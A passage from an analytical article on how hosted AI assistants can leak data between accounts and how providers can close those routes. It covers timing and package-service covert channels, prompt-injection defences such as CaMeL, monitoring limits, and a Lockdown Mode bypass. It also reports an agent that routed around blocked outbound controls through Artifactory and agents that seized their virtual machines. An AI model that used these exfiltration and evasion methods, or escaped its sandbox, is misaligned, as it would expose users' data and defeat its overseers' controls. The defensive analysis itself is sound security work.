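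Load is harder to separate, because few providers would accept the delays that fixed shares cause. If a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and has 1,000 active accounts, an equal fixed share allows each account one request a second. An installation that needs 50 requests then takes 50 seconds, even when everyone else is idle.

Capping each account's use is cheaper but leaves a slow channel. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals, the average response time is the average service time divided by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the fraction of capacity in use. At half load, the average response time is twice the service time. A sender who can push the load to 90% raises it to ten times the service time, which a receiver will notice after a few requests. A sender limited to 1% of capacity raises it only to about 2.04 times. Individual response times vary so much that the receiver would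 then need about 10,000 measurements to read one bit, and would still misread one bit in six.

On the same server, a 1% limit allows ten requests a second. At that rate, leaking the 20 bits of a six-digit code would take over five hours, with about three errors. An attacker with ten receiving accounts could cut this to roughly half an hour. The protection from a per-account quota therefore depends on how well the provider limits the opening of new accounts.

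Separating the model's cache by account prevents one customer from detecting another's prompts, but the more text the customers have in common, the more processing the model has to repeat.

### Outbound paths

A firewall that allows only listed destinations blocks direct connections to any others, but the DNS resolver needs a list too, as the AgentCore leak showed. Checking the address is not enough for the provider's own APIs, because in Rehberger's attack on Claude the file went to a permitted address with the attacker's API key. A proxy can replace any key the code supplies with the session's own, so that uploads can reach only the user's account.

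Someone will eventually make a mistake in such rules, which is a reason to enforce them in two places. OpenAI is putting one set of network controls around each high-risk research sandbox and an independent set around the cluster of machines it runs on. If each layer had a hole on 1% of days, and the holes were independent, both layers would have a hole on the same day about once every 27 years. The benefit disappears if engineers copy the same faulty list into both layers.

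It also disappears if both lists correctly permit a service that can itself connect to other systems. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet directly. The agent then went through Artifactory, which the sandbox was allowed to contact. Under OpenAI's new rules, high-risk sandboxes may not have any route to the internet, either directly or through another system.

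Outbound controls would not have prevented the theft of email between ChatGPT accounts, which took place inside OpenAI's systems.

### What a microVM changes

A flaw in the kernel that containers share may let code in one container take over the machine and reach the others. iximiuz Labs recommends against running untrusted code on a shared kernel because researchers now report such flaws often. On July 9, two of OpenAI's agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. With microVMs, each sandbox has its own kernel, and an attacker who defeats it still has to break the software that separates the virtual machines. Each sandbox needs extra memory as a result.

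A microVM does not close a channel through a package service that both accounts can reach. When Ann changes a label on the service, her sandbox sends a permitted network request, which the microVM correctly passes on. Ben's sandbox reads the label with another permitted request. Neither sandbox needs access to the other's machine, so the channel works even if the machines are on different continents.

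MicroVMs give each customer a separate kernel but not necessarily a separate processor. Two microVMs on one chip may still share its cache, so the fast timing channels measured in laboratories remain possible unless the provider runs different customers on different chips.

### Keeping private data away from shared services

An attacker can steal data through an assistant that has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. Willison (2026) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An email assistant needs private data, and anyone can send it untrusted text, so the practical choice is to stop it from sending data out. Data can also leak between accounts through any internal service where one account can leave something that another can find, so those routes must be closed too.

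Software outside the model can enforce this with a flag that turns on once a session has read a web page, an email or a stranger's file. After that, the session may use connectors or write to shared services, but not both. The hard part is deciding what counts as untrusted. Of the three routes in Check Point Research's study of ChatGPT accounts, the shared conversation and the custom GPT could turn the flag on immediately because someone other than the user wrote them, but a pasted prompt would not because it arrives as the user's own message.

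A stricter rule cuts the sandbox off from every shared service once a connector has brought private data into the session, regardless of where the instructions came from. This also covers pasted prompts, but it prevents users from installing a library halfway through work on their email.

### Tracking each piece of data

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced a more precise method, CaMeL, in 2025. It uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program step by step. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the first model turns the user's request into a plan written in a restricted form of the programming language Python. The second model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. The interpreter runs the plan, labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call.

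Suppose a user asks for the total on an emailed invoice, and the email contains a hidden instruction to copy the mailbox to a package service. The instruction may affect the second model, which reads the email, but that model can only return a wrong total. The first model, which writes the plan, never receives the email, so the instruction does not add a step to the plan.

If the user pastes the malicious instruction instead, the first model treats it as a genuine request. It may plan to fetch a task from the package service, as in Bukhteyev's attack, but the fetched text is only data and cannot add steps to the plan. If the attacker puts the whole theft into the pasted prompt, however, the plan will include reading the mailbox and writing to the service. Only the labels can then help, by showing that the mail is readable only by the user but the property is readable by every account. With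 a suitable policy, the interpreter blocks writing the mail to the property.

This protection is lost if the email enters a sandbox that can contact the package service directly. A program there can encode or rearrange the text without the interpreter being able to track it. The policy therefore has to treat running code in such a sandbox as showing the data to every account, unless the provider first blocks the sandbox's access to the package service.

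*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks and completed a comparable share of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks on agents with tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when several agents, each protected by CaMeL, work together. In one test, a coordinating agent asked a second agent for job applicants' details from a database and a third to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. Someone had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans, but the coordinator included the tainted summary in its request to the third agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

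Peters-Gill and colleagues repaired this with multi-CaMeL, in which agents pass instructions and untrusted data to each other separately. They extended AgentDojo to teams of agents and tested five models:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

An attacker who knows the weakness can choose the attack that works, so the 0.2% is less safe than its closeness to zero suggests. The agents in these tests also had no policies on who could receive data, so the results measure the protection the plan provides, not the protection from labels that would stop a pasted prompt. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest with the strongest models.

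*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that Python's flexible types and error handling make it difficult to give strong guarantees about information flow. Untrusted text can also influence which of the planned steps run. If a plan installs one library when an email is urgent and another when it is not, the choice of download reveals one bit about the email. A plan written before anyone has read the email also cannot handle a request such as "do whatever my manager asks in her message".

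Later designs address other gaps. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal way to state rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. *SPA* (2026) extends the method to agents that keep their work between requests and tests them on sequences of related requests. This matters for hosted assistants because a file the assistant makes from private email while answering one message may still be in the sandbox when the user sends the next.

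### Monitoring and user approval

Monitoring can reveal a channel that nobody thought to close, but a careful attacker would leave little to detect by encrypting a few hundred characters and writing them only once. If one session in a million carries stolen data, a monitor that catches every such session but also flags one in a thousand legitimate sessions would produce about a thousand false alarms for each real theft.

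OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research systems. These are decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. A decoy file on a package service would cause few false alarms and could catch an agent exploring the server, but it would not catch two sandboxes exchanging messages at a location set in advance.

User approval can't stop transfers that the system does not recognise, such as ChatGPT's name lookups. Nor has a user who lets ChatGPT read Gmail agreed to send the mail elsewhere. Approval works better for sending a message, because the user can see the recipient and the text. But someone who has approved dozens of harmless requests that day may not read the next one.

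### An assistant that needs libraries and email

Consider an assistant that reads email and installs libraries from a shared service. The service has writable properties and a lockout that affects everyone, and code in the sandbox can look up any domain name. Each measure, used alone, leaves the following routes for stolen email:

| Measure | Properties | Lockouts | Name lookups | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
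| Built-in libraries only | Closed | Closed | Open | Missing libraries |
| One package service per account | Closed | Closed | Open | More servers |
| Read-only mirror, filled in advance | Closed | Open | Open | Late updates, missing libraries |
| Separate lockouts | Open | Closed | Open | Very little |
| Outbound controls, lookups included | Open | Open | Closed | Upkeep of the lists |
| MicroVMs | Open | Open | Open | Memory |
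| No shared services or lookups after reading email | Closed | Closed | Closed | No installing midway |
| CaMeL, with the sandbox treated as public | Closed | Closed | Closed | Some tasks do not fit |
| Monitoring and approval | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught | Sometimes caught | False alarms, interruptions |

The last three rows depend most on getting the details right. CaMeL, for example, closes the routes in this table only by keeping email out of the sandbox, which would stop the assistant from charting emailed figures.

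A provider can still let a sandbox install libraries if it finishes the installation before copying in private data. When a user asks for a chart, the provider starts a sandbox and installs the libraries from a read-only mirror. It then cuts off the network and copies in the user's figures. The program can read private data only after it has lost every route to another account.

If the user later asks for a map, the model needs another library. The provider can build a second sandbox, install the library there and copy the files across, though this causes a delay. But the model has now read the email, and its choice of library may carry a message. A choice among a thousand libraries holds about ten bits, so two downloads could convey a six-digit code. The receiver would still have to detect which libraries the sandbox requested, and filling the mirror in advance removes the simplest way to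 do that. The receiver might still be able to use timing, because recently used files may load faster from the mirror's memory. A provider could remove that signal by giving each account a separate mirror or by holding every reply until a fixed time after the request.

If the email connector can send messages, a hijacked session can also use it to email data directly to the attacker, and no sandbox control will stop this. *Operationalizing CaMeL* similarly notes that defences that simply permit or block email can fail, because an injected instruction can produce a plausible message. A provider could let the assistant read email but not send it, or require approval for each new recipient.

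An assistant built this way would still share machines with other customers and depend on correct configuration. But an attacker would have to exploit slow timing effects or find a new flaw, whereas ChatGPT's package service had storage that any account could read and write.

### How OpenAI redesigned its research systems

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI combined several of these measures. It removed Artifactory, required microVMs for all its research sandboxes and initially blocked all their outbound connections. Its longer-term design assumes that an attacker may take over any single sandbox, service or machine. OpenAI is also preventing sandboxes and compromised services from changing their own network restrictions, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach.

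That last item is the most relevant to channels between sandboxes, but also the least specific. High-risk sandboxes may still use a service that supplies cached copies of web pages. If one sandbox can add a page to the cache and another can tell that it is there, the two can communicate. In an example from OpenAI's report, an agent puts a message into a web address stored on a shared index page. Closing this channel would require separate caches or a fixed set of pages, and OpenAI has not said which it chose. Its plan also includes no measures aimed at timing channels.

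OpenAI announced these changes for its research systems, not for ChatGPT. A company can stop its own experiments or block their use of a library more easily than it can impose the same limits on paying customers. OpenAI gives no figures for cost or lost speed, so the redesign does not show how expensive or slow similar protection would be for ChatGPT's users.

### Lockdown Mode and its bypass

OpenAI offers ChatGPT users an optional protection called Lockdown Mode, intended for people who handle sensitive data. OpenAI released it to business customers first and extended it to personal accounts in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, it limits or turns off features including live web access, live connectors, file downloads and Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long investigations. Malicious instructions can still reach the model,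 but the mode is meant to leave them no way to send data out. Willison welcomed this approach.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* states that the setting does not guarantee protection against data theft. Companies that manage their employees' accounts can leave connectors on, and OpenAI advises them to avoid actions whose effects a malicious outsider could see. This advice applies Kemmerer's question in practice, because a change becomes a channel when the wrong person can detect it.

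Lockdown Mode probably would not have closed the package-service channel. The mode turns off live connectors, so a hijacked session could not have fetched mail from Gmail. But ChatGPT can still work on uploaded files, and the help page does not list installing libraries among the restricted features. A session might therefore have written the contents of an uploaded file to a property. No published test covers this combination.

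Bukhteyev found a different way around Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can display a preview of a web page it has written, and the preview runs in a browser sandbox on the user's device, separate from the sandboxes in OpenAI's data centres. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), ChatGPT intercepted the preview's direct attempts to open a new window, but the sandbox still allowed pop-up windows and did not apply its restrictions to them. A page embedded inside the preview had its own way of opening a pop-up, which ChatGPT did not intercept. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* adds that the preview asked for approval before contacting outside addresses, but pop-ups were treated differently.

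The attack could begin with a malicious custom GPT. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that in ChatGPT Classic, the older desktop application, the window opened without a click and the user's messages went to the attacker's server with no sign on the screen. OpenAI removed the two permissions responsible on September 18, 2026, and the researchers confirmed that their method no longer worked. This repair is stronger than the original protection, which left some uses of the permissions unguarded, because a page cannot use a permission that the sandbox no longer grants.

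The preview had a second flaw. Parameter Labs, a security company, showed that a shared ChatGPT link could run an attacker's code with access to the victim's logged-in account after one click on the preview. Both flaws were in a feature that displays web pages, outside the model and the network controls in OpenAI's data centres, so a provider that wants to block every way out has to cover the user's browser too.

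### Where the protection belongs

Security companies favour a separate product that the customer buys. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT hit by a zero-click, server-side vulnerability*, Pascal Geenens of Radware argued that businesses "cannot rely on built-in safeguards alone", because attackers will use assistants in ways that providers did not foresee. Radware sells security products, and Check Point's *AI Security Solutions* advertises a platform that covers employees, applications and agents, but their commercial interest does not make the argument wrong. Such a product can stop employees from connecting a sensitive mailbox or opening an unknown GPT, scan prompts before employees send them, and apply one set of rules to assistants from several providers.

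But a customer's product can act only on what it can detect. In the ShadowLeak attack, the stolen email left directly from OpenAI's cloud, so the customer's own defences could not detect the transfer (The Hacker News, *ShadowLeak Zero-Click Flaw Leaks Gmail Data via OpenAI ChatGPT Deep Research Agent*, 2025). The package-service channel was even further out of the customer's reach, since the data moved between two sandboxes inside OpenAI.

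When Lockdown Mode reached personal accounts, analysts disagreed about whether organisations needed OpenAI to provide such protection. In CSO Online's *OpenAI’s Lockdown Mode is trying to solve the problem that it created* (2026), Erik Avakian of Info-Tech Research Group said they did not, because they had long used network segmentation and minimal permissions. Dennis Xu of Gartner replied in effect that only OpenAI can control traffic leaving its systems. Flavio Villanustre, a security chief at LexisNexis Risk Solutions, agreed that customers have only partial control. He considered running the AI on the customer's own premises the most secure choice but impractical for most organisations. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research saw a weakness in relying on providers, because each can restrict only its own product.

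Xu is right about channels between accounts. Even a company that segments its own network perfectly cannot control which server its employees' ChatGPT sandboxes share with those of strangers. Avakian's methods are still useful for deciding how much data the assistant can reach.

Training the model doesn't require a list of channels, because a model that recognises a suspicious task may refuse to write stolen email to a property, a folder name or something nobody has thought of. OpenAI is expanding its training on interactions between agents so that messages from unverified sources are less likely to mislead the agents. But the protection is only statistical. At the 0.1% success rate that Anthropic reported for single attacks, a malicious GPT with 100,000 users would still succeed against about 100 of them. Training also has no effect on an attacker who runs their own code in a sandbox to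 watch for traces that other customers leave.

Only the provider can change what the sandboxes share, so separating accounts is the provider's job. Customers have to take the result largely on trust, but a company about to connect its mailboxes can ask which services its sandboxes share with other customers, and whether the provider regularly tests them with two unrelated accounts.
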